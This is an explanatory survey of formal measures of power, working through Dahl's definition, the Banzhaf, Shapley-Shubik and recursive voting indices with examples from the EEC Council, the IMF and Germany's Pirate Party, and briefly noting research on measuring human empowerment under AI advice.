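# Formal measures of power in game theory, politics, networks, control theory and reinforcement learning

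## What a measure of power has to specify

A formal measure of power is a rule for turning a description of a situation into a number for how much power an actor has in it. The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The description can be a set of voting rules, a map of who deals with whom, or a model of what follows from each possible action. There are five main families: indices of voting power, scores of an actor's position in a network, control theory's measures of which states an actor can reach, an information measure called empowerment, and measures from reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards) of how much reward an actor could attain. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another, usually because the designers made different decisions before any calculation.

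### Dahl's difference in probabilities

Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, a definition political theorists debated for two decades. Under this definition, a policeman who sends traffic down a side street has some power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who orders them to keep to the right has none, because they would do so anyway.

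Dahl put this into symbols with a student named Jones and a book that Jones was unlikely to read over the holidays:

p₁ = probability that Jones reads the book if Dahl threatens to fail him = 0.99

p₂ = probability that Jones reads the book if Dahl makes no threat = 0.01

The amount of power, M, is p₁ − p₂, here 0.98. If Dahl only asks politely and the probability stays at 0.01, M is zero. The same subtraction works for institutions. If the US Senate would pass a tax increase with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the President, and with probability 0.1 without one, M is 0.3. M is negative when the attempt makes the outcome less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead.

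The number means little on its own, so Dahl wanted a full statement of power to include its base (the right to fail Jones), its means (the threat) and its scope (holiday reading) as well as its amount (0.98). He also required that A act before B responds. If a company's president announces policies and everyone obeys, but the head of sales proposed each policy first, the order of events suggests that the head of sales holds the power.

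Comparing the power of two actors is harder. Dahl could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination with near certainty. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say who had more power, because no valid method combines the kind of response, the number of people affected and the change in probability into one scale. A researcher has to use the purpose of the study to decide which cases are comparable.

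### Power to, power over, and power that nobody uses

Dahl's definition concerns power over other people. Another tradition treats power as the ability to do or obtain something, whether or not anyone else has to give way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) groups Max Weber with Dahl, and places Thomas Hobbes, Hannah Arendt and Peter Morriss in the second tradition. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes these as rival views of the basic notion of power. Some theorists regard power over others as one kind of ability, the ability to impose one's will, while others think the two ideas are too different to combine. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, defines power as the extent to which an agent can voluntarily determine whether an outcome occurs. The outcome may be a social relation, so this definition allows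 for both ideas.

A measure should distinguish a person's influence over their own results from their influence over other people's, because the two can differ. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, call the first freedom and the second power. To assess both, they hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary the person's own, and list the results that person could bring about. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl pick offices x, y and z in that order, and Ben and Carl both like x best and z least. Ana has three options for herself but only two for each colleague: Ben gets x or y, and Carl gets y or z. Carl, who picks last, has one option for himself and no effect on the others.

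People also disagree about whether power exists only when it is used. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, say that it does. They hold that a power relation requires a conflict of values, a threatened sanction, and someone who gives way for fear of it. An armed sentry who orders a trained soldier to halt has exercised no power if the soldier would have obeyed an unarmed man just as promptly. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes the opposite view. His example is a mafia godfather whose henchmen carry out his wishes before he voices them. If they would act whether or not he gives the order, Dahl's M for the order is zero, yet the godfather is more powerful than a boss who has to plead. Abizadeh's test is whether an outcome would come about if the actor favoured it. By that test, John Stuart Mill had power over his wife under Victorian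 law, though he deplored having it.

Most formal measures fit Abizadeh's view on this point, since they calculate what would follow from actions the actor may never take. They then need to separate capacity from luck, because a citizen who always agrees with the majority gets every result she wants but may have no influence over any of them.

Someone can also have power over which questions come up at all. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) starts from conflicting findings about American communities, where sociologists kept finding that power was concentrated and political scientists kept finding it widely spread. Studies of decisions overlook what Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 article calls nondecision-making, the practice of keeping actual decisions to "safe" issues by shaping values, institutions and procedures. Suppose the chair of a board selects ten of thirty proposals each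 year and then casts one vote among many. Any score computed from the votes on those ten proposals gives the chair the same power as an ordinary member. A voting record can also overstate power. If a President sends Congress only the bills that it will accept, a perfect record of passage is no evidence of power over Congress.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that can only give advice, translates both ideas into formal terms. Dahl's "otherwise" becomes a default course of events, and power is how far an actor can move things away from it. Agenda control becomes a reduction in what a person can still guarantee, made before any particular choice comes up. In 1974 the political theorist Steven Lukes added a further form of power, shaping what people want. Oberman's model leaves this out, as does any measure that takes people's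 goals as given.

### The choices behind the number

The designer of a measure must decide which outcomes count, whether to include goals, what to assume about other people's behaviour and the actor's competence, whether cost and time matter, whether groups get their own scores, and what data to use. In *Voting Power*, a survey of voting indices, Napel (2017) borrows the game theorist Robert Aumann's comparison of different measures to road maps and geological maps of the same ground. The comparison is a fair defence of having many measures, but readers still need to know what each one measures.

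Comparing power by counting outcomes is difficult. In Dahl's example, he could get his son to bathe and to brush his teeth, while a neighbour's son served his father breakfast in bed. Having two responses to the neighbour's one does not settle whether Dahl had more power. The cautious rule is to rank position X above position Y only if the actor could bring about from X everything available from Y, and something more. Oberman builds on an ordering of this kind. This ordering leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a wealthy person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options that the other lacks. A measure that never falls when an actor gains options cannot reverse the ordering, so two such measures can contradict each other only over the unranked pairs, which in practice include most of the interesting ones.

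Goals are one way to rank those pairs. Without them, a choice between two shades of grey paint counts for as much as a choice between keeping a job and losing it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats a goal as a description of how a person would like the world to be, and bases its scores on roughly how many such goals the person can attain. Someone therefore has to write a list of possible goals. Scoring by reward brings back the problem of luck, because a person who receives a fortune whatever they do has a high attainable reward and no control over it. For this reason, Oberman requires a measure to track "steering, not luck".

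The assumption about other people can change a score completely. In Napel's opening example, three parties hold 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass it, so all three have the same position under the rules. The smallest party is critical, meaning that a change in its vote would change the result, exactly when the other two disagree.

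| How the two larger parties behave | Chance that the smallest party is critical |
|---|---|
| Each votes yes or no at random | 0.5 |
| As observed, if they have split on one vote in ten | 0.1 |
| As modelled, if their programmes imply a split on three bills in ten | 0.3 |
| As opponents, always combining against it | 0 |

The random assumption gives a priori power, which depends on the rules alone. Napel recommends it for comparing roles and designing constitutions, but warns that it may help little in predicting a particular vote. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who wrote a standard treatment of the subject, went further and argued that the forces behind actual power are too complex to analyse, and that attempts to include them end up describing "who does get what" instead of "who can get what". Basteck and Lojkine answer this well by fixing the preferences of the others and varying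 only those of the actor. The result still describes what the actor could do, given the opposition the actor really faces. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, arguing that power is a property of a game's rules and not of anyone's preferences. That objection has force against using the actor's own preferences, but much less against using other people's.

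A measure can instead treat others as opponents and calculate what the actor can secure whatever anyone else does. Oberman adopts this view and connects it to the republican idea in political philosophy that a person is unfree when someone else could interfere at will, even if they never do. Suppose a person follows an adviser's suggestion 30 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses well, and a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0. With a kind adviser, the person gets 1 per round, but the guaranteed average is only 0.7 because the adviser could start suggesting bad choices.

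Many measures also assume that an actor always finds the best available action. Under this assumption, a person who has one attempt at a safe with a thousand possible combinations can open it, because entering the right combination is one of the available actions. But in reality, a person who does not know the combination would succeed only one time in a thousand. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead model people as boundedly rational, held back by limited information, imperfect execution and the behaviour of others. This is more realistic, but the score then depends on a psychological model that may be wrong.

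A measure of power can easily omit what someone gives up to use that power. In one of Dahl's illustrations, the President has a nine in ten chance of protecting a veto by promising a judgeship to five senators. Dahl's measure M includes this probability but not the judgeships, which the President cannot promise again. The economist John Harsanyi later amended Dahl's definition to include opportunity costs. Measures usually account for time with a deadline or a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, a result one step later counts for nine-tenths as much, and roughly the next ten steps matter.

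A group's power need not equal the sum of its members' scores. If the parties with 37 and 15 per cent merge, the new party holds 52 per cent and decides everything. The party with 48 per cent, which had as much power as each of them before the merger, can then decide nothing. Dahl allowed groups, offices and governments to count as actors, so the analyst has to say which alliances are firm enough to treat as a single actor.

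Data may well be the strongest constraint. Voting rules are usually public, but records of who persuaded whom rarely exist. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax policy between 1946 and 1954. They had the roll-call votes but no record of the lobbying beforehand, so they treated each vote as a sign of the senator's earlier position. Dahl saw that this would reward a "chameleon", a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and joins it. Senators George and Hoey both ranked high in both areas. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey simply followed George, but if Hoey did, the method would have given him the same high rank even though he influenced nobody. Dahl still kept his definition of power as a standard for showing how practical substitutes fall short.

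### Networks, decision processes, bits and concentration

A network is a set of nodes, such as people or firms, and the links between them. If Ben knows Ana and Carl, who do not know each other, the network has three nodes and two links, and every message between Ana and Carl passes through Ben. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as an adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each node. Each entry is 1 if the two nodes are linked and 0 if they are not, or it gives the strength of the link, such as the percentage of one firm that another owns. Centrality is any score that rates a node by its position in the network, as recorded in this table.

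A Markov decision process is a model of choice over time that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the actor, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward at each step. A policy is a rule for which action the actor takes in each state. For example, a worker is either outside or inside an office. Outside, the worker can wait or try a stiff lock that opens 80 per cent of the time. Each period inside brings a reward of 1, and once inside, the worker stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, being inside is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Being outside is worth nothing under the policy "wait", and under the policy "try the lock" it is worth V, where V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), or about 8.8.

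A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an actor has two actions that reliably lead to two different results, an observer who sees the result learns one bit about the action. With four actions, the observer learns two bits if each leads to a different result, and none if all four lead to the same result. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes a system that keeps changing but offers only one action. The observer learns zero bits about the action over one, two or three steps, because an actor with only one action can't control how the system changes.

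The last two terms describe how unequally a set of actors shares something. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. For the three parties' votes, it is 0.48² + 0.37² + 0.15², or about 0.39. Under the majority rule, each party has a third of the power, so the index for power is 0.33, the lowest value possible with three actors. If one actor holds everything, the index is 1.

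The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two actors, taken over all ordered pairs (including each actor with itself), divided by twice the mean. The gaps between the vote shares are 11, 33 and 22 points. They add up to 132 when counted in both directions, an average of 14.7 over the nine pairs. The mean share is 33.3, so the coefficient is 0.22. The coefficient for three equal shares of power is 0.

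Adding seven powerless actors to the three equal parties raises the Gini coefficient from 0 to 0.7 but leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 0.33, because only the Gini coefficient is affected by actors with no power. Neither statistic changes if every actor's power falls by half, so a measure of concentration cannot replace a measure of how much power each actor has.

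## Weighted votes in the European Economic Community and the IMF

From 1958 until 1973, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg held about 6 per cent of the votes but had no power over decisions made by qualified majority. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso were probably the first academics to demonstrate this, in 1976 (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*).

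### Counting the votes that matter

A simple game describes a voting rule as a list of the groups that can pass a proposal, called winning groups. The full membership must be a winning group, the empty group must not be, and a winning group must still win when someone joins it. The function v(S) equals 1 if group S wins and 0 if it loses. In a weighted voting game, S wins when its members' votes add up to at least a fixed threshold, often called the quota. Some voting rules cannot be expressed this way. Napel gives the example of US federal legislation, which involves the House, the Senate, the Vice-President and the President.

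A voter i is critical to a group S of other voters if S loses without i and wins with i. With n voters, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible groups of others. The Banzhaf measure is the fraction of them to which i is critical:

ψᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all groups S that exclude i

If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, all these groups are equally likely, so ψᵢ is the probability that i's vote decides the result. A voter's normalised Banzhaf index is its ψ divided by the sum of all voters' ψ.

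In the 1958 Council, each member faced 32 possible groups of the other five. Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the others had exactly 11 votes between them, and they never did, because each had an even number. Belgium was critical when the others had 10 or 11 votes. This required two of the three large states and the Netherlands, which gives three groups, or six when each is counted with and without Luxembourg. France needed the others to have between 8 and 11 votes. Five groups qualify if Luxembourg is left out:

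- Germany and Italy
- Germany, Italy and Belgium
- Germany, Italy and the Netherlands
- Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands
- Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands

Counting each coalition with and without Luxembourg gives ten in which a given large state is critical. The six members were critical 42 times in total, so the normalised index is 10/42 (5/21) for each large state and 6/42 (3/21) each for Belgium and the Netherlands.

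The Shapley-Shubik index instead supposes that voters join a proposal's supporters one at a time. It gives each voter the share of all possible orders in which that voter turns a losing group into a winning one:

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where s is the number of voters in S

The factorials count the orders in which S arrives before i and everyone else arrives after. Luxembourg never makes the difference, so we can leave it out and use the 120 orders of the other five states. Belgium makes the difference when it comes fourth, after two large states and the Netherlands. There are three such trios, and each can arrive in six orders, which gives 18 orders out of 120, or 9/60. The Netherlands has the same score. The three large states share the other 84 orders equally, so each scores 28/120, or 14/60.

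| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf measure | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 0.31 | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 0.19 | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A small change to a voting rule can change how much power a member has. For certain decisions about coal and steel, the European Communities' *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* kept the same weights but required the twelve votes to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed a fourth member to pass a proposal, and Luxembourg could be that member.

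Luxembourg also gained power when the Community grew. After Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community* gave Luxembourg 2 votes out of 58 and set the threshold at 41. Its share of the votes fell to 3.4 per cent, but it was now critical when the only other states in favour were the four largest, with ten votes each, or three of those four plus Belgium and the Netherlands. These cases account for 5 of the 256 possible groups of other members, which gives Luxembourg a Banzhaf measure of about 0.02. Brams and Affuso called this effect the paradox of new members. Kovács and colleagues expect it to happen again if six Western Balkan countries join the European Union, with the smallest present members gaining power and the largest losing it. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia joined as well, every present member would lose power.

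The two indices give nearly the same results for the 1958 Council, and Napel notes that they always rank the members of a weighted voting game in the same order. Their values can still differ greatly. For the UN Security Council, ignoring abstentions, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy calculates that a permanent member has about ten times the power of a rotating member on the normalised Banzhaf index, and about a hundred times on the Shapley-Shubik index. The order can also differ when a voting rule cannot be expressed with a single set of weights. The present EU Council requires 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the population, and Kovács and colleagues found a rare case there in which the indices rank members differently.

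### Influence on the result or a share of a prize

The indices differ because their inventors were trying to measure different things. Lionel Penrose, a psychiatrist and geneticist with a training in mathematics, published the first of them in 1946, when people hoped that the United Nations might become a world government. He asked how much more often than half the time a voter ends up on the winning side. If everyone votes at random, the answer depends directly on the Banzhaf measure:

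probability of getting the result one votes for = ½ + ψ/2

In the 1958 Council, this gives France a 66 per cent chance of being on the winning side, Belgium 59 per cent and Luxembourg 50 per cent, so Luxembourg's successes were entirely luck. Penrose also argued that a country's power in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters, because one citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the electorate. A country with four times as many voters would then have twice the power.

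Penrose's work was largely forgotten. The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik revived the subject with *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), which applied Shapley's theory of how much a player can expect to gain from a cooperative game. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented most of Penrose's measure in the 1960s, while US courts were deciding whether every citizen's vote had to count equally.

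The sociologist James Coleman arrived at the same idea in 1971 but measured the power to block a proposal separately from the power to pass one. In the 1958 Council, 14 of the 64 possible voting patterns pass a proposal, so Coleman's "power of a collectivity to act" is 22 per cent. France is critical in 10 of those 14 patterns, which gives it a power to prevent action of 71 per cent. It is also critical in 10 of the 50 patterns that fail, which gives it a power to initiate action of 20 per cent. The high threshold made it much easier to block a proposal than to pass one, which the Banzhaf measure alone does not show.

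In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue that treating two ideas as one caused decades of confusion. The first, "I-power", is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, and the second, "P-power", is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The Banzhaf measure fits I-power and the Shapley-Shubik index fits P-power.

The prize interpretation of voting power fits three parties bargaining over a fixed number of ministries, but not a council voting on a pollution limit, which affects the winners and losers of the vote alike. It also requires voters to make binding deals, which is hardly possible in a secret ballot. And it cannot express an absolute amount of power. In a committee of three, each member is critical half the time under majority rule and a quarter of the time under unanimity, but each member's Shapley-Shubik index is one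 third in both cases.

Normalising the Banzhaf measure creates the same problem. Suppose a committee has three members with one vote each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If a fourth member with one vote joins and the threshold stays the same, each original member's probability of being critical rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but their normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) identifies this mistake in a dispute about whether four Mediterranean countries should vote as a bloc in the EU Council. Critics of power indices had objected that the bloc's normalised index would be 0.247, less than the four countries' separate total of about 0.32. But the bloc's probability of being critical would be 0.355, well above that of any one of its members. A country that wants to influence policy should care about this probability, even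 if the bloc also makes other countries more powerful.

The Shapley-Shubik index has a better defence than the division of spoils. Napel points out that proposals are usually negotiated before the vote. If the keenest supporters join first, the voter who completes the majority is the least enthusiastic one whose support is needed, and can demand changes in return. Or suppose members are choosing a budget, and each prefers totals closer to their own ideal. Under majority rule, the ideal of the middle voter (counting by weight) defeats every alternative. If every ordering of the members' ideals is equally likely, the Shapley-Shubik index is each member's probability of being that middle voter. This is influence over what the proposal contains, which seems more relevant to a body that drafts its own proposals than the probability of deciding a fixed yes-or-no question.

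### The decision threshold at the International Monetary Fund

The Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has 191 member countries. Each receives the same number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its financial contribution. Most decisions need 50 per cent of the votes, and some important ones need 85 per cent. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) calculates every member's normalised Banzhaf index at each threshold from 50 to 87 per cent.

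| Country | Share of votes | Index at 50% threshold | Index at 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |

At a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs. The American index falls steadily as the threshold rises. The index for medium-sized countries rises, falls and rises again, because at moderate thresholds one such country can easily replace another, while at high thresholds a winning group needs several of them.

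Petróczy looked for the voting threshold at which members' power indices best match their shares of the votes. The sum of the absolute gaps between the two is smallest at 59 per cent. The Euclidean distance, based on squared gaps, is smallest at 58 per cent. The largest proportional gap for any single country is also smallest at 58 per cent, where it is under 3 per cent and belongs to Japan. At that threshold, the United States has an index of 16.93 per cent, close to its share of the votes. An earlier formula, ½(1 + √Σw²), where w is each member's share of the votes, gives a similar threshold of 60.91 per cent.

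The recommendation of 58 or 59 per cent is convincing only if the votes are fair, and Petróczy notes that they still differ substantially from the shares that economic data would imply. A higher threshold also makes proposals harder to pass. About half of all possible groups can pass a proposal when the threshold is just over 50 per cent, but only 26 per cent of them can when it is 58 per cent.

When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, the United States and Japan have the same normalised index, although only the United States has a veto. It has more than 15 per cent of the votes, so nothing can pass without it. The indices are equal because most groups that reach 85 per cent only just reach it, and would fail if Japan left. Coleman's power to prevent action would show the difference more clearly, because it is 100 per cent for the United States and lower for Japan.

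Petróczy rejects the Shapley-Shubik index for the IMF because the Fund has a few large members and many very small ones. She illustrates the problem with an example in which one voter holds 20 per cent of the votes, small voters share the rest equally, and the threshold is 50 per cent.

| Number of small voters | Large voter's normalised Banzhaf index | Large voter's Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
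| 50 | 47.67% | 25.49% |
| 100 | 74.40% | 24.75% |
| 200 | 97.74% | 24.88% |
| 300 | 99.89% | 24.92% |

The two columns reflect different assumptions about the small voters. If each tosses a separate coin, they divide almost evenly, and the large voter nearly always decides the result. With 50 small voters, it already does so in about 93.5 per cent of votes. The Shapley-Shubik figure follows if the small voters share a common inclination, so that every proportion of yes votes among them, from none to all, is equally likely. The large voter then decides only when between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of them are in favour, which has a probability of one quarter.

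Petróczy cites the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the influence of the largest shareholder in real voting bodies of this kind. This is good evidence for companies with scattered shareholders, but weaker evidence for the IMF, where small countries in the same region or with similar debts may vote together. Felsenthal and Machover would reply that a measure that assumes shared inclinations is no longer a priori, because it adds a claim about behaviour to the voting rules. But assuming that countries vote independently also has a large effect on the result, so it would be sensible to report both the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices for the IMF.

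### Postulates, paradoxes and a recursive measure

Theorists also judge indices by postulates, which are properties that any reasonable measure should have. Some are hard to dispute, such as that renaming the voters should not change their scores and that a voter should score zero exactly when they are never critical. The dominance postulate says that if Ana can replace Ben in every winning group, Ana should score at least as high as Ben. The Holler-Packel index, which counts only winning groups with no member to spare, violates this postulate. In Napel's example, the voters have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and the threshold is 51, and the voter with 20 votes scores lower than each voter with 15.

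Other tests come from apparent paradoxes. Suppose Ana has five votes, Ben has three and three colleagues have one each, with a threshold of eight. Ana is critical to 9 of the 16 possible groups of other voters, and the five voters are critical 19 times in total. If Ana gives Ben one vote, she and Ben can each block any proposal, and the colleagues' votes make no difference. Ana's normalised Banzhaf index rises from 9/19 to 1/2, although she has given a vote away. The paradox again comes from normalising, since Ana's probability of being critical falls from 9/16 to 8/16. This example is adapted from one by the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy. A 1980 study found a similar effect when the IMF amended its Articles of Agreement for the second time, as 38 countries lost voting weight but gained power on the Banzhaf index.

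Both classic indices have problems with members who can veto a proposal. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes five postulates about such members. The Banzhaf measure fails four of them, as a committee of three that decides by unanimity shows. Each member has a veto and a score of 1/4, but if they merge into one bloc, it scores 1, more than their combined 3/4. Abizadeh and Vetta think a bloc's score should not exceed its members' total when each of them already has a veto, and that when three people must agree, each should have at least a third of a dictator's power.

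The Shapley-Shubik index gives each of them a third, but it fails two of the other postulates. One requires that adding a member with a veto, and changing nothing else, leave the relative power of the existing members unchanged. Suppose Ana needs the support of either Ben or Carl to pass a proposal. The Shapley-Shubik index gives Ana four times Ben's power, but five times if Dana joins with a veto. On the Banzhaf measure, the ratio is three in both cases.

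The measure that passes all five is their own, from Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*. They object that the older indices give voters no credit for a result that would have happened without them. When three people vote 3–0 under majority rule, nobody is critical, yet all three helped to pass the proposal. The recursive measure scores each voter in each possible voting pattern as follows:

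- 1 if the voter is critical
- 0 if the voter is on the losing side
- otherwise, the voter's average score over all the patterns that result when one member of the winning side changes their vote and the result stays the same

The voter's power is the average of these scores over all patterns. A 3–0 vote can become 2–1 in three ways. Each voter is critical in two of them and on the losing side in the third, so each scores 2/3 for the 3–0 vote. Over all eight patterns, each voter's average is also 2/3, compared with a Banzhaf measure of 1/2. In the 1958 Council, the recursive measure is 0.52 for each large state, 0.38 for Belgium and the Netherlands, and still 0 for Luxembourg.

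Abizadeh and Vetta chose the five tests themselves, so the recursive measure's passing all of them is weaker evidence in its favour than it may seem. The measure fails an older postulate about vetoes from Felsenthal and Machover, which Abizadeh and Vetta set aside because they think it concerns the value of power and not power itself. Their argument is good, but it shows that the choice of postulates depends on what one already thinks power is. The recursive measure also moves away from Dahl's question of what an actor can change. In a 3–0 vote, no single voter could have changed the result, and the 2/3 measures how much each voter contributed to it. The recursive measure is therefore good for dividing responsibility for a decision, but the Banzhaf measure is better for identifying who could have changed it.

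## Predicted and observed voting power in Germany's Pirate Party

In 2010, Germany's Pirate Party adopted the voting platform LiquidFeedback to find out what its members thought of policy proposals. Each member had one vote and could delegate it to another member for a single issue, a policy area or all issues. If Ana delegated to Ben, and Ben to Carl, then Carl voted with a weight of three. Members could take their votes back at any time. A few members collected so many delegations that others called them super-voters and questioned whether the system was democratic.

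Votes on the platform were public, under pseudonyms, so its records can be used to test voting power indices in a way that isn't possible for the IMF or the Council of Ministers. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) studied the complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

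Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The Gini coefficient of delegations received rose over the period. Before a delegation, the delegate and the person delegating had voted the same way 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for two random voters. Delegates therefore often used their extra votes to support their own opinions rather than those of the voters they represented.

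### Potential and exercised power

Kling and colleagues measured power directly in two ways. A voter's potential power is the share of votes in which their weight was large enough to settle the result, given how everyone else voted. Their exercised power is the share of votes whose result would have been different without them.

Proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority. Suppose Carl has ten votes and everyone else splits 58 to 32 in favour. The proposal gets 68 per cent if Carl supports it and 58 per cent if he opposes it, so he has potential power. Without his votes, it would get 64 per cent and fail. He therefore exercises his power only if he votes yes.

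Potential power grew roughly in proportion to a voter's weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. The average ratio of exercised to potential power was 0.34, and the study concludes that super-voters "use their power wisely". That conclusion seems generous, because only one of a delegate's two choices can reverse the result, so a delegate who tossed a coin would have a ratio of about 0.5.

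Members with more delegations agreed with the majority more often. Kling and colleagues suggest that these members felt social pressure not to block a proposal in public. But the records would look much the same if other members were following their lead, in which case members with more delegations had more influence than either measure shows.

Removing all the delegated votes leaves 84.9 per cent of results unchanged. This treats members who delegated as if they had not taken part, so it does not show what would have happened if they had voted themselves.

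### Changing the assumption about other voters

For each vote, the researchers also estimated the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices from the weights of the participants, using a million simulated votes. Both indices understated potential power, and the gap was larger for voters with more delegations.

Both indices treat yes and no votes as equally likely overall, but members approved about 71 per cent of the proposals they voted on. This rate is close to the two-thirds threshold, so a delegate could swing the result more often than the indices predicted. Kling and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to members' approval rates. Its parameters were 3.00 and 1.17, which give a mean of 0.72. The researchers then used the voting records to build three new indices.

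The table applies each assumption to an invented case in which Carl has ten votes, 100 other people have one each, and a proposal needs more than two-thirds of the votes. The last two columns show how well each index fitted the party's records, with lower numbers meaning a better fit. Squared error compares predicted and observed power on average for each voting weight, and perplexity tests the predictions for individual voters in individual votes.

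| Index | Assumption about the other voters | Chance that Carl decides | Squared error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Each tosses a coin | 0.3% | 1.320 | 297.9 |
| Shapley-Shubik | All share one approval rate, and every rate is equally likely | 10% | 0.903 | 78.6 |
| Beta | Each has a separate approval rate, drawn from the fitted curve | 60% | 2.220 | 227.8 |
| Regression | Each votes separately, and approval rises slightly with weight | 72% | 2.266 | 232.0 |
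| Beta2 | All share one approval rate, drawn from the fitted curve | 15% | 0.627 | 76.6 |

Carl's vote decides the outcome when between 64 and 73 of the others vote yes. If they vote by coin toss, about 50 vote yes, and the total rarely reaches 64. If each approves independently with probability 0.72, the total is usually near 72, and Carl's vote decides most outcomes. A shared approval rate makes the totals vary much more, as in Petróczy's example of one large voter and many small ones.

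The beta2 index fitted best, with a squared error about 31 per cent below that of the Shapley-Shubik index. But its perplexity was only slightly lower, so most of the improvement over the Banzhaf index came from the assumption of shared opinions, which the Shapley-Shubik index also uses. The researchers also estimated the curve from the records they used for the test. Records from another organisation would be a harder test, especially as Leech's evidence on large shareholders favours the Banzhaf index.

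### The dispute over a priori power

In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis say they think that adjusting the indices cannot fix their flaws. They imagine a Council of seven governments with one vote each, where five votes pass a proposal. Any standard index gives each government a seventh of the power. The governments are ordered from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. Governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can never form a winning group on their own, because any change that they all prefer to the present policy would also appeal to government 5.

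Of the 21 possible groups of five, Garrett and Tsebelis keep only the three without gaps: 1 to 5, 2 to 6, and 3 to 7. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three groups, so each has 3/15 of the power. Governments 2 and 6 belong to two groups and have 2/15 each, while 1 and 7 belong to one and have 1/15 each. By this reasoning, the standard indices overrate governments with extreme views, such as the United Kingdom's at the time, and underrate those in the centre.

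Their other objection is that an index computed from the Council's votes leaves out the power the European Commission gains by drafting proposals, which the Council finds hard to amend under some procedures. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, call such problems "congenital" and recommend modelling how governments with known preferences would act at each stage.

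Felsenthal and Machover found a mistake in the seven-government example. If each government votes for the proposal or the present policy, whichever is closer to its own position, all those on one side of the midpoint between the two vote yes and all those on the other side vote no. Governments 2 to 6 therefore cannot vote yes while 1 and 7 both vote no. Removing that group changes the numbers, but the objection still holds because the three central governments belong to both remaining groups, 1 to 5 and 3 to 7, while each of the others belongs to only one.

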